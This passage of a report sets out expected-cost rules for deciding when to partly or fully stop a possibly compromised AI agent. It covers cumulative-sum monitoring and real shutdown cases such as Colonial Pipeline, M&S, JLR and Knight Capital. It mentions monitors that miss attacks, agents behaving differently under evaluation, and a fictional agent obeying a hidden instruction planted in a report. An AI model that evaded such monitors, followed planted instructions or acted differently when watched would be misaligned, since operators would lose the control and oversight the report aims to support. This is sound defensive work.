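Let h be the harm that a compromised agent does per hour, t the length of the check in hours, and q the chance that the check clears the agent if it is clean. Checking adds an expected cost of p·h·t, for the harm done in the meantime. It saves an expected (1 − p)·q·S, because some clean agents pass and the company avoids a needless stop. Checking first is worthwhile if:

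p·h·t < (1 − p)·q·S

If the £10 million would disappear evenly over 24 hours, h is about £417,000. Suppose phone calls clear a clean agent half the time, so q is 0.5 and the saving on the right is about £92,000. An hour's check costs about £34,000 on the left, so it is worth making, but a three-hour check costs £103,000, which is more than it saves. The longest check worth making takes about two hours and forty minutes. If the company can suspend payments while the clerk makes the calls, h falls and she can take longer.

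An inconclusive check raises p from 8.3 to about 15 percent, because half of clean agents would have passed. A second check of the same length and quality, on something unrelated to the first, would still be worth making, since it would cost about £64,000 and save £85,000, but a third check would not.

All this assumes that the check never clears a compromised agent. A compromised agent that passes goes on to do the full £10 million of damage. If a one-hour check wrongly cleared one compromised agent in ten, its expected cost would rise by £78,000, to £112,000, and the manager would do better to stop at once. Checking first is better only if the check wrongly clears fewer than about 7 percent of compromised agents. A check that consists of reading the agent's own log could easily miss more.

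AI tools can speed up such a check, but they can also get it wrong. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes responses to an incident. If the proposals are inconsistent with one another or with the network's limits, the system holds them back and seeks outside feedback, for example by trying them on a simulated copy of the network.

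In practice, harm rarely builds at a steady rate. OpenAI's agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. When harm compounds like this, each hour does more damage than the last, and the manager doesn't know how many hours have already passed. When harm is fast, waiting can be pointless as well as harmful. The thief who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed about three minutes, so the theft could be over before a manager had found out whom to call.

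*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* optimises how long to wait before acting on alarms. It studies a computer network with few hackers among its users, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Because the optimal waiting time was difficult to use in practice, the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, the simpler rule outperformed both a policy based on Bayes' rule alone and the common practice of acting after a fixed number of alarms.

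### Evidence that builds up slowly

A careful thief may never set off a strong alarm. He could redirect a modest payment every few hours, and each one would look like an ordinary mistake. To catch him, the company has to combine weak signs over time without letting months of harmless oddities build up into a false alarm.

The usual tool is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total that rises when a new observation is more typical of a compromise and falls when it is more typical of normal work. The total never drops below zero, so a long quiet spell cannot offset evidence of a later attack. When the total reaches a chosen level, the test raises an alarm.

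Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays an account that is new to the company in 5% of hours when it is clean and in 50% of hours when it is compromised. An hour with such a payment is ten times as likely under a compromise, so it scores +1, the base-10 logarithm of ten. An hour without one is about half as likely under a compromise, so it scores −0.28. In a clean week the running total keeps dropping back to zero, while during a compromise it rises by an average of 0.36 an hour.

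| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 1,000 hours (six weeks) | About 8 hours |
| 4 | At least 10,000 hours (14 months) | About 11 hours |

Raising the alarm level by one makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds only three hours to the delay. In general, the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the formula for the time between false alarms, which is used in the middle column. Page's test also has the shortest worst-case delay among tests with the same false-alarm rate, at least when false alarms are rare.

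The test is still too slow for some thefts. At £417,000 an hour, an eight-hour delay cost the wholesaler £3.3 million. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that faint changes take longer to detect. If a compromised agent paid new accounts in only 15 percent of hours, a test tuned to that rate would need nearly four days to reach level 3. The standard test also treats each hour of delay as equally bad. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a modified version for cases where the harm from delay multiplies. This version may suit an agent that keeps gaining access.

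Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) keeps running totals of how surprising an agent's behaviour is on several measures. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), when a trained version of the test caught a language model making things up, it did so within 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) of the start. A simpler method with the same rate of false alarms took 31 tokens.

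An agent may finish its work before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recordings of agents using tools, in runs of up to four tasks, to test two monitors that add up evidence in a similar way. One assumed the same two rates as the wholesaler's example, 5 percent and 50 percent. It stopped 31 of 48 runs, after an average of 2.7 tasks, but the other 17 ended before it raised an alarm. The second monitor, which allowed for a range of possible rates, missed 23 of the 48. The paper concludes that for short runs, operators also need to limit what the agent can access and check its actions as it works.

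The test also needs a stable baseline of normal behaviour. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift. If the wholesaler's vendor updates the model, the agent may start choosing different suppliers for good reasons, and the total will climb.

### Learning when to act

Page's test determines when to raise an alarm, but someone still has to decide when to interrupt the service. Hammar and Stadler (2021) study this second decision in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing when to act if one can always wait for another observation, but waiting has a drawback.

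Researchers built a working imitation of a company network with 31 components, such as web servers and databases, and ran it in 30-second steps. At a random moment, an attacker starts scanning the network and breaking into servers. The defender sees only the number of severe alerts, lesser warnings and login attempts in each step. Its only move is to block the gateway, which shuts out the attacker and every customer. The defender earns 10 points for each step of service and loses 100 for each step under attack. It also earns 100 points for blocking the gateway during an attack, but loses 100 for blocking it when there is no attack.

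Hammar and Stadler proved that the best strategy is to block the gateway once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. The wholesaler's rule has the same form, but Hammar and Stadler's threshold also accounts for what the defender might learn by waiting. Since the defender cannot see the probability directly, they trained a program on simulated attacks to decide from the alert counts when to block. It learned to block, with high probability, once the total number of alerts passed about 130, and scored close to an ideal defender who knows exactly when the attack begins. A defender that reacted to the first alert shut the service too early in 80 percent of the trials.

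The figure for such a defender would probably be worse on a real network. In these simulations an attack begins after two and a half minutes on average, so even a hasty defender has a fair chance of being right. On a network that goes months between attacks, the first alert would nearly always be false.

In a second paper, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the same researchers gave the defender three moves in a fixed order. The first revokes users' certificates to recover stolen accounts, the second blocks the internet addresses that triggered alerts, and the third blocks the gateway. They proved that, under a condition their measurements roughly met, each move has its own evidence threshold, at least as high as the one before it. Blocking the gateway, which shuts everyone out, therefore takes at least as much evidence as either earlier move, which fits the case for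 trying partial stops first.

The program faced three attackers of increasing skill. It stopped nearly all the intrusions and seldom acted before one had begun. It outscored a defender that acted on every alert, a commercial-style intrusion blocker called Snort, and an older method with a single threshold. It did less well against the two more skilled attackers, whose alert counts mostly overlapped with those of a normal day. A compromised agent that does its usual work through its own account would pose the same difficulty.

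Companies can adopt the form of these rules but not the numbers. Hammar and Stadler found that the older method worked best when set to a 75 percent probability of intrusion, far above the wholesaler's 2 percent. Their scoring penalizes a needless shutdown much more than another 30 seconds of observation. Hammar and Stadler also acknowledge that their attackers follow a script, which limits the practical use of the results. A real intruder who knew the alert threshold could try to stay just below it.

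### When the figures are guesses

Nobody knows how often agents like the wholesaler's become compromised, and the £10 million is also a guess. Putting such guesses into a formula can make them look more reliable than they are. One way to guard against this is to try each figure at ten times and one-tenth of its value and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the expected cost of continuing, p·L, which the manager compares with the £200,000 cost of stopping.

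| Probability of compromise | Loss of £1 million | Loss of £10 million | Loss of £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83% | £8,300: continue | £83,000: continue | £830,000: stop |
| 8.3% | £83,000: continue | £830,000: stop | £8.3 million: stop |
| 83% | £830,000: stop | £8.3 million: stop | £83 million: stop |

The decision to stop holds if either estimate is too low or if one of them is up to four times too high, but not if one is ten times too high. Better figures are still needed, and this exercise shows which ones are worth improving. The company can count false alarms over a few months, use the clerks' practice days to improve its estimate of S, and cap L by asking the bank for a daily limit. The base rate will remain the least reliable figure, because a company that has never found a compromise cannot tell whether it has had none or missed them all.

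The company should treat S the same way. If a stop would leave care homes short of food, and the company puts the total harm at £1 million, the threshold rises to 10 percent and the alarm alone no longer justifies a stop.

Harm that cannot be undone needs separate treatment. An average works well for a company that will face the same choice many times, because its losses and savings even out. But if a £10 million theft bankrupted the wholesaler, there would be no later savings to make up for it. ASD advises organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

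Owners can adjust the threshold for a stop by giving permanent losses more weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the medical threshold to reflect how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. Similarly, if the wholesaler's owners regard a pound they can never recover as four times as bad as a pound spent on a stop, their threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The weight is a value judgement, so the owners should choose it themselves rather than leave it to whoever is on duty.

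Some permanent harms are small. The AI assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could not undo it, but few people would shut down a booking system to prevent that. Stopping can also do permanent harm, for instance if an agent controls a furnace that cracks as it cools. The manager therefore needs a short list of the severe, irreversible results that could follow from stopping or from continuing. At the wholesaler, it might include large payments to new accounts, which the bank may be unable to recall. The company could hold those payments for a person's approval after any credible alarm, even one too weak to justify stopping the rest of the agent's work.

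## What shutdowns, false alarms and delays have cost

The wholesaler's figures of £200,000 for a stop and £10 million for a theft are invented, but several real organisations have faced the same choice and reported the cost to lawmakers, regulators or shareholders. None of them had a compromised AI agent. Colonial Pipeline, the Co-op, Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover had intruders in their business networks, and the trading firm Knight Capital had an automated system placing unwanted orders. But their staff had to act on similarly thin evidence, and their figures give an idea of how expensive a stop can become and how fast losses can grow during a delay.

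### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in its business network and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut. This timeline comes from written testimony to Congress by Joseph Blount, the chief executive.

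The supervisor knew that criminals had got into the business network, but not whether they had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Nobody could rule out physical sabotage of the pipe either, so staff later drove 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage. The supervisor did not have to wait for Blount, because Colonial's "stop-work authority" lets staff halt operations when they see a danger.

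Blount defended the decision at a hearing a month later. The full record is in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He said it was worth shutting the pipeline down if there was a "one percent chance" that the control network was compromised. Under the wholesaler's rule, a 1 percent threshold makes sense only if the stop could prevent at least 100 times as much harm as it causes.

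That is a lot to ask, because this shutdown did great harm. The pipeline stayed down until Wednesday afternoon, and one senator put the number of filling stations without fuel at nearly 16,000. Blount described people filling bin bags with petrol and fighting in queues. Harm a hundred times as great would mean about a year and a half without the pipeline, or a disaster such as a major explosion. An intruder who could change the pressure in the pipe might conceivably cause such an explosion. But DarkSide, the group behind the attack, does not usually target control systems, and by the time of the hearing investigators had found no evidence that it had entered Colonial's.

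The supervisor was still probably right, because the order to stop may have done much less harm than the outage as a whole. Colonial ran small sections of the pipeline by hand that week, but its operations team thought repairing the business systems it needed would be quicker than running the whole line by hand. If the pipeline could not run normally without those systems, it would probably have had to stop soon anyway. In that case, the supervisor's order would have held back only the fuel that could have flowed before then, and 1 percent becomes a much more reasonable threshold.

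Colonial may have shut down because it could not work out what to charge its distributors. Cybersecurity Dive cites reports by CNN and the newsletter Zero Day that the attack had disabled the company's billing system. White House officials said on 10 May that Colonial had acted partly to keep the ransomware out of its operational networks, but S&P Global still described the exact reason as unclear.

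The timing suggests that Colonial stopped the pipeline to contain the attack, not because of billing problems. A control-room supervisor gave the order within about an hour of the ransom note, and Blount told senators that a company needs days to find out what such an attack has damaged. He had an obvious interest in presenting the stop as a safety measure, but he was under oath, and the supervisor probably could not have known much about the billing system by then. Billing could still help explain why the pipeline stayed down for five days, and the evidence against that is weaker. Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems in the week of the hearing, so it can deliver fuel without some of its finance software, but Blount did not say what those systems did.

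Both accounts may therefore be partly true, with one explaining the shutdown and the other the slow restart. The billing account is a useful warning for anyone mapping dependencies. Nothing was wrong with the pipe or, as far as anyone knows, with the controls, yet the company could not operate normally because of a problem with software in its offices.

Colonial left the pipeline in a safe state. Staff kept the fuel under pressure and read the gauges in the field, which made the restart quicker. They had little experience to draw on, since the whole system had only been down before for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium.

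Colonial also paid a $4.4 million ransom the day after the attack because it did not yet know how much of its network was affected. Its backups turned out to be good, but checking them took days. The decryption tool it got from the attackers worked imperfectly. The Department of Justice later recovered most of the bitcoin Colonial had paid.

When a senator asked whether Colonial Pipeline's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyber attack on consumers or the economy, chief executive Joseph Blount said the company had not approached it that way. Ignoring harm to outsiders usually biases an operator towards carrying on. But outsiders bore most of the harm from Colonial's shutdown, so ignoring them made it easier to shut down on weak evidence.

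### The Co-op and Marks and Spencer

In April 2025, intruders broke into two large British retailers, the Co-op and Marks and Spencer (M&S), by impersonating people who worked for them. Both companies responded by shutting off some of their systems, and executives from both explained their decisions to MPs in July.

| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| Time from break-in to discovery | About an hour | Two days |
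| What the company shut off | Remote access, then all communication in one zone of its network | Many connected systems, though more than half of its systems were unaffected |
| What customers could still use | Shops, card payments and online shopping | Shops |
| Length of the main disruption | About two weeks | Nearly seven weeks without online shopping |
| Company's estimate of lost profit | £107 million | £300 million before insurance |

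The Co-op's staff restricted access in stages as the evidence grew. Rob Elsey, the group's chief digital information officer, described the response in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On the evening of Friday 25 April, security software flagged an employee's account for malicious behaviour. His team spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and by Sunday it had restricted remote access. The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact a website belonging to the attackers, which is how ransomware often arrives.

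The Co-op's defences blocked the addresses they recognised as dangerous. But the network was making 4,000 website contacts a minute, and Elsey could not be sure that the defences recognised every dangerous address, so his team paused all communication in that zone. The team then found that the intruders had reached several of the main controllers, and it continued the pause for about a week while it rebuilt some 40 key pieces of equipment.

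Elsey's team saw what looked like the first step of a ransomware attack and cut the connection, and the ransomware never ran. This is good evidence that the stop prevented an attack. But it came too late to protect customers' data. By 2 May the Co-op had established that the intruders had copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. A wider stop on the first evening might have protected that data, but at that point the team had seen only one misbehaving account.

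Co-op (2026) attributes £107 million of lost profit and £285 million of lost revenue to its own "protective action". Companies more often blame the criminals for the whole loss. The figures are unaudited, and some of the profit would have been lost even without a shutdown, since £21 million of the £107 million is one-off costs that may include repairs. Part of the loss also came after the systems were restored. Convenience shoppers were buying lunch elsewhere by then, and the disruption affected food-store sales for the rest of the year.

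The harm varied across the Co-op's businesses. Shops stayed open, but the depots that supply them went back to slow paper processes. The Co-op had to give priority to shops on islands and in the Highlands, where customers had nowhere else to shop. Its legal-services staff all signed in through the system that Elsey's team had locked down, so they stopped taking new clients and concentrated on urgent cases. The insurance business was unaffected.

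M&S staff discovered late in the afternoon of Easter Saturday that an intruder had broken into the company's systems two days earlier, on 17 April. The crisis team met at ten that night. Archie Norman, the chairman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that M&S had a mixture of old and new systems, so interconnected that it was hard to isolate one from another. He said that closing systems was the right thing to do, but that it was part of the reason the attack hurt the business so much.

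About a third of M&S's clothing and homeware sales are online, and Norman put the loss at £10 million of profit for each week the online business was closed. Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025) reports that the closure lasted nearly seven weeks, so it accounts for about £70 million, less than a quarter of the £300 million estimate. A manager who counted only lost online sales would have badly underestimated the cost of the stop.

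Much of the remainder came from stock in the wrong place. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports extra food waste in the first half of the year and, mainly in the second half, discounts to clear unsold seasonal clothes. Profit from fashion, home and beauty fell by more than half.

The results also provide a check on the £300 million. Adjusted profit fell by £210 million, and would have fallen by £310 million without a £100 million insurance payment. M&S recorded another £131 million of incident costs separately. If the attack caused all of this, it cost about £440 million before insurance. That figure is rough because taxes and other costs rose in the same year, while food sales grew strongly.

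Acting sooner probably helped the Co-op lose less than M&S, but the two businesses differ too much to say how much difference it made. The Co-op had separated its payments and online shop from the rest of its network before the attack, so it could stop one part without losing the others. It also depends less on online sales. Spending data in Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* show that customers' average daily spending fell by 11 percent at the Co-op in the first 30 days, and by 22 percent at M&S while its online shop was closed.

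Neither Marks & Spencer's figure nor Co-op's includes the losses of other firms. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the cost of cyber incidents, included suppliers and franchisees when it estimated that the two attacks together cost £270 million to £440 million (Paganini, 2025, *The financial impact of Marks & Spencer and Co-op cyberattacks*). It made that estimate in June 2025, before either company had finished counting its losses, and the estimate now looks low.

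### Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down far more than either retailer. Intruders attacked the carmaker at the end of August 2025. Computer Weekly's *Cyber attackers damage Jaguar Land Rover production* reports that the company emailed workers at its Halewood plant early on a Monday morning to tell them not to come in. JLR said it had responded by "proactively shutting down our systems". Production stopped worldwide, including at its main British plants.

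JLR had shut down, but on 10 September it said it now believed that the attack had affected some data, according to ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover u-turns on cyber attack containment claims*. It is unclear whether the intruders took the data before the shutdown. If they did, shutting down that Monday could not have protected it.

JLR extended its production pause to 1 October in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 23 September, which also described plans for a phased return. P.B. Balaji, the chief executive, later told investors in a JLR presentation that production had returned to normal by mid-November, about ten weeks after it stopped.

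The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The cost estimate comes from a model, and Wells (2025) reports a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It covers lost production, the response, rebuilding the computer systems, and supply chain losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Many of the suppliers lost orders even though they had not been hacked and had no say in the decision to shut down.

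The £1.9 billion is the cost of the attack and the shutdown together, though people often quote it as the cost of the shutdown alone. If the intruders would have halted the factories anyway, JLR would have faced most of that cost whatever it decided. Balaji called it "the production shutdown we initiated", so the company accepts that it made the choice, but his statement doesn't establish how long the factories could have kept running.

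JLR (2026) reports that revenue fell by 20.9 percent to £22.9 billion in the year to March 2026, and that profit before tax and exceptional items was only £14 million. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the shutdown, because US tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models also contributed.

Restarting took far longer than stopping in all these cases. Colonial needed 15 minutes to shut its pipeline and five days to reopen it. Norman told MPs that M&S had to rebuild systems and protect them against a second attack before reconnecting them, whereas people imagine changing a fuse and turning the lights back on. A company that assumes a one-day outage is likely to greatly underestimate the cost of a shutdown.

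The wholesaler's manager should check whether her £200,000 estimate assumes too short a stop. If the stop lasted three times as long as she expected and cost three times as much, her threshold for shutting down would rise from 2 to 6 percent, still below the 8.3 percent chance of compromise after an alarm.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide

Nobody can observe what would have happened if these companies had decided differently. The evidence about what the shutdowns prevented is fairly good for the Co-op, where staff saw software inside the network trying to contact the attackers, but there is almost none for Colonial, where investigators found no intruder in the network the supervisor was trying to protect. The main witnesses are also executives who approved the shutdowns or had to defend them afterwards, so they had reason not to tell a parliamentary committee that they had panicked.

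These shutdowns are also atypical. They are well documented because they were large enough to empty petrol stations or supermarket shelves, whereas a company that isolates a server for an hour and finds nothing probably leaves no public record. Even large incidents can stay hidden. Norman told MPs he had reason to believe that two major attacks on big British companies had gone unreported in the previous four months.

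The average stop therefore probably costs much less than these did. All four companies also turned out to have a real intruder somewhere in their networks, so their experience cannot show how often companies shut down over a false alarm. The cases also leave out companies that saw a warning, kept running and were right to do so. A success rate for shutdowns based on famous cases would count only the stops that made the news.

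### Knight Capital

The cost of delay is easier to see when a system loses money for as long as it runs. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight no longer used, and the new orders switched it on. The function kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold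 about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

The firm had no procedure for staff to follow once trading began. Its technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused the old function to start running on those servers as well. They were trying to repair a system they did not yet understand, which would have been much safer with it switched off.

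Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, stopping after ten minutes would have saved roughly $360 million. This estimate is only illustrative, because the final loss also depended on what Knight had to pay to get rid of the shares. By stopping, Knight would have lost some of a morning's business, and nothing it could have learned in the extra 35 minutes was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This makes Knight a much clearer case than Colonial or JLR, where either stopping or continuing could have been disastrous.

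Knight's own software, which no outsider had hijacked, did something its operators did not want, too fast for them to keep up. An AI agent that goes against its instructions could put its operator in the same position. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the agency's rule on controls for automated trading.

### Deaths during hospital outages

Knight could have stopped with little harm to anyone else, but a hospital that stops puts its patients at risk. Staff who lose their computers may have to work without on-screen patient records, test results and prescriptions. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) tries to measure how this affects patients by studying ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

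The researchers matched a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They then compared changes in outcomes at the attacked hospitals with changes over the same period at hospitals that were not attacked. The second group gives an estimate of what would have happened without the attacks, which is missing for Colonial and JLR.

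The analysis of deaths covered only patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere, so the patients they admit afterwards may be more or less ill than usual, and that alone could change the death rate.

About 3 in 100 of these patients normally die in hospital, but during an attack about 4 in 100 did. The number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. The researchers estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the whole period. This estimate excludes younger patients with other insurance and anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive further.

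The study measures the effects of attacks, not of decisions to shut down. Criminals locked the computers in some hospitals, while staff in others may have switched systems off to stop the ransomware from spreading, and claims data cannot distinguish the two. A hospital therefore cannot conclude that it should keep a compromised system running, since the attack might then cause a longer outage and more deaths. But it should not treat switching off as a safe default. A hospital that relies on an AI agent to order tests or schedule treatment should consider how many patients a shutdown would put at risk, and a practised fallback could save lives.

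### False alarms and slower responses

Most false alarms never lead to a shutdown, but someone has to spend time investigating them. That is usually an analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 such practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The number in the title reflects how the problem feels to analysts and is not a measured rate.

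The interviews are more useful on the causes of these alarms. The analysts said that most were triggered by real events that had legitimate explanations. If three of the wholesaler's suppliers change banks overnight because they belong to one group, a detector should flag the change, and no amount of tuning would enable it to determine that the change was innocent.

Newer figures suggest that AI has not solved the problem of false alarms. The Hacker News reports that 5.8 percent of AI-related alerts are genuine, which means about 16 false alerts for every real one. If each takes half an hour to check, an analyst spends a full working day on false alarms for every real problem. That still costs much less than a shutdown, provided the analyst checks later alerts as carefully as the first.

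There is good reason to doubt that people do. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and timed how quickly they responded to alarms from patients' monitors. About 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care, and 99 percent on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more of these unnecessary ones in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so part of the delay may have come from other demands of a busy shift. But the staff at Knight had also learned to ignore a type of message that was hardly ever important, and the ones they received on 1 August were important.

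The wholesaler's detector goes off only about four times a year, so its staff are more likely to stop believing it than to tire of it the way a nurse tires of a monitor. If they ignored one alarm in ten after a run of needless stops, the wholesaler would save £240,000 over three years by avoiding stops, but lose an average of £1 million to theft.

Telling staff to take every alarm seriously is unlikely to work for long, because they will keep seeing alarms that turn out to be false. The company would do better to make the response less disruptive. If an alarm delayed the agent's payments for an hour while a clerk phoned the suppliers, instead of sending the whole purchasing department back to paper, staff would have much less reason to ignore the next one.

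## How much to stop, and in what order

The wholesaler can choose from several partial stops, such as holding the agent's payments while a clerk phones the suppliers. The table below lists the options from the mildest measure to a full shutdown. The speeds are rough and assume that staff have set up each measure beforehand.

| Measure | Harm it prevents | What it costs | How fast it works | How it can fail |
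|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval for each action | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Staff time and a queue | Minutes | Reviewers approve without looking |
| Read-only access | Payments, changes and deletions | All work that changes anything | Minutes for each system | The agent can still read secrets and leak them |
| Revoked credentials | Anything that the agent or a thief does with those keys | All work that uses the keys, including other agents' | Minutes, or days if another company controls the keys | A service honours an old approval, or the agent has a key that nobody listed |
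| Blocked network traffic | Leaks, and new instructions from outside | Tasks that need outside services | Minutes | A thief uses stolen keys from another network |
| Replacement by a fallback | Further actions by the agent | Slower work and a backlog | Hours | The fallback uses data that the agent altered |
| Halting the agent everywhere | Actions by every copy that staff can find | All the agent's work, and perhaps evidence | Minutes for known copies | An unlisted copy or a scheduled job carries on |
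| Full shutdown | Further harm through the operation, including harm from altered records | The whole output, and harm to people who rely on it | Minutes to stop, often weeks to restart | Stolen data is already gone, or the halt itself is dangerous |

Requiring human approval keeps the most work going. At the wholesaler, two clerks would have about six minutes to check each of the agent's 150 daily payments, enough to compare the account number with the copy that the agent cannot edit. ASD recommends that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval, because a compromised agent could class its own thefts as routine. Dehghantanha describes a related measure, the dry run, in which the agent keeps proposing actions but none take effect. The proposals may show investigators what the agent was about to do, although ASD warns that agents can behave differently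 when they seem to be under evaluation.

If an agent appears to be misusing its tools, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling the tools or switching the agent to read-only ones. Read-only access prevents the agent from moving money or changing records, but the Drift thieves wanted to copy data, and they could have done that almost as well with read-only tokens.

Revoking credentials deals with both kinds of harm. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued in a talk abstract for NIST (2026) that responders have to contain an agent by what it is authorised to do, not by where it sits in the network. An agent that works through cloud accounts may have no single machine to isolate. But revocation can fail without anyone noticing. In ASD's customer-support scenario, the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions cached at start-up, so it can still use account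 functions that should need a fresh check each time. Staff should test the credentials themselves after revoking them to check that they no longer work.

Blocking all outgoing traffic also halts many agents, because they reach their language model over the internet. A narrower block that allows traffic only to a few approved addresses keeps the agent running, but data can still leak through those addresses.

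There is some disagreement about how narrow a stop should be. In its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute argues for containing the smallest possible unit, for example by disconnecting one outside service or switching to another model, while everything else keeps running. It gives the example of a fictional manufacturer whose planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships an unauthorised order at night. In the version with the better outcome, monitoring software detects the instruction and blocks the shipment without stopping other operations.

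That works if the software correctly identifies the faulty part. Early in a real incident, staff seldom know which part is faulty, and stopping only the report would miss a fault in a tool or the model. The AI Safety Institute itself expects organisations to stop too much when they can control an AI system but cannot see what it is doing. Until they know more, that may be better than stopping too little.

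### Three cost bands for the wholesaler

Suppose that in a partial stop, the wholesaler has the bank hold every payment to a new account and removes the agent's right to change the supplier file. This costs £20,000 in staff time and late orders, and prevents 80 percent of the £10 million loss. The other £2 million could still go to accounts that the attacker added months ago, which no longer count as new. A full shutdown costs £200,000 and prevents the whole loss.

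With p as the probability of compromise, the expected costs are:

- continue: p × £10 million
- partial stop: £20,000 + p × £2 million
- full shutdown: £200,000

Continuing and the partial stop cost the same when p × £8 million equals £20,000, which means p is 0.25 percent. The partial stop and the full shutdown cost the same when p × £2 million equals £180,000, which means p is 9 percent. The manager should let the agent continue if p is below 0.25 percent, choose the partial stop if it is between 0.25 and 9 percent, and shut down if it is above 9 percent.

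| Probability of compromise | Continue | Partial stop | Full shutdown | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £10,000 | £22,000 | £200,000 | Continue |
| 1% | £100,000 | £40,000 | £200,000 | Partial stop |
| 8.3% (after the alarm) | £830,000 | £186,000 | £200,000 | Partial stop |
| 15% (after an inconclusive check) | £1.5 million | £320,000 | £200,000 | Full shutdown |

When the manager could only stop everything or nothing, the alarm alone justified a full shutdown. If she can also choose a partial stop, it saves her about £14,000 compared with the full shutdown. But if the partial stop prevented 75 percent of the loss instead of 80, its expected cost would rise to about £227,000 and the full shutdown would be cheaper. Few companies could estimate the share of the loss a partial stop would prevent to within five percentage points.

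The outcomes behind the two averages also differ greatly. A full shutdown costs £200,000 after every alarm. The partial stop costs £20,000 after eleven in twelve alarms and about £2 million after the other one. Owners who could not survive a £2 million loss may prefer the shutdown, even though its false alarms cost more.

The manager can do better than either by using them in sequence. She orders the partial stop at once, has a clerk phone suppliers for an hour, and shuts everything down only if the calls do not clear the agent. If the loss builds up evenly over 24 hours, the partial stop reduces it from £417,000 an hour to £83,000, so waiting an hour adds only about £7,000 to her expected costs. If the calls clear a clean agent half the time, as before, she has a 54 percent chance of needing the full shutdown, which costs a further £180,000. The expected cost of the whole plan is about £124,000.

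This depends on the calls never clearing a compromised agent. If they wrongly cleared one in ten, the plan would cost just over £200,000, and she would do better to leave the partial stop in place. The plan also needs a partial stop that staff can easily undo. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises making containment reversible and dealing with ongoing harm first.

A stop that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse is also the best candidate for automation. ASD recommends protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Software can do this in seconds, and if it does so by mistake, the wholesaler loses some staff time rather than a day's deliveries.

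### Cutting the agent off from outside

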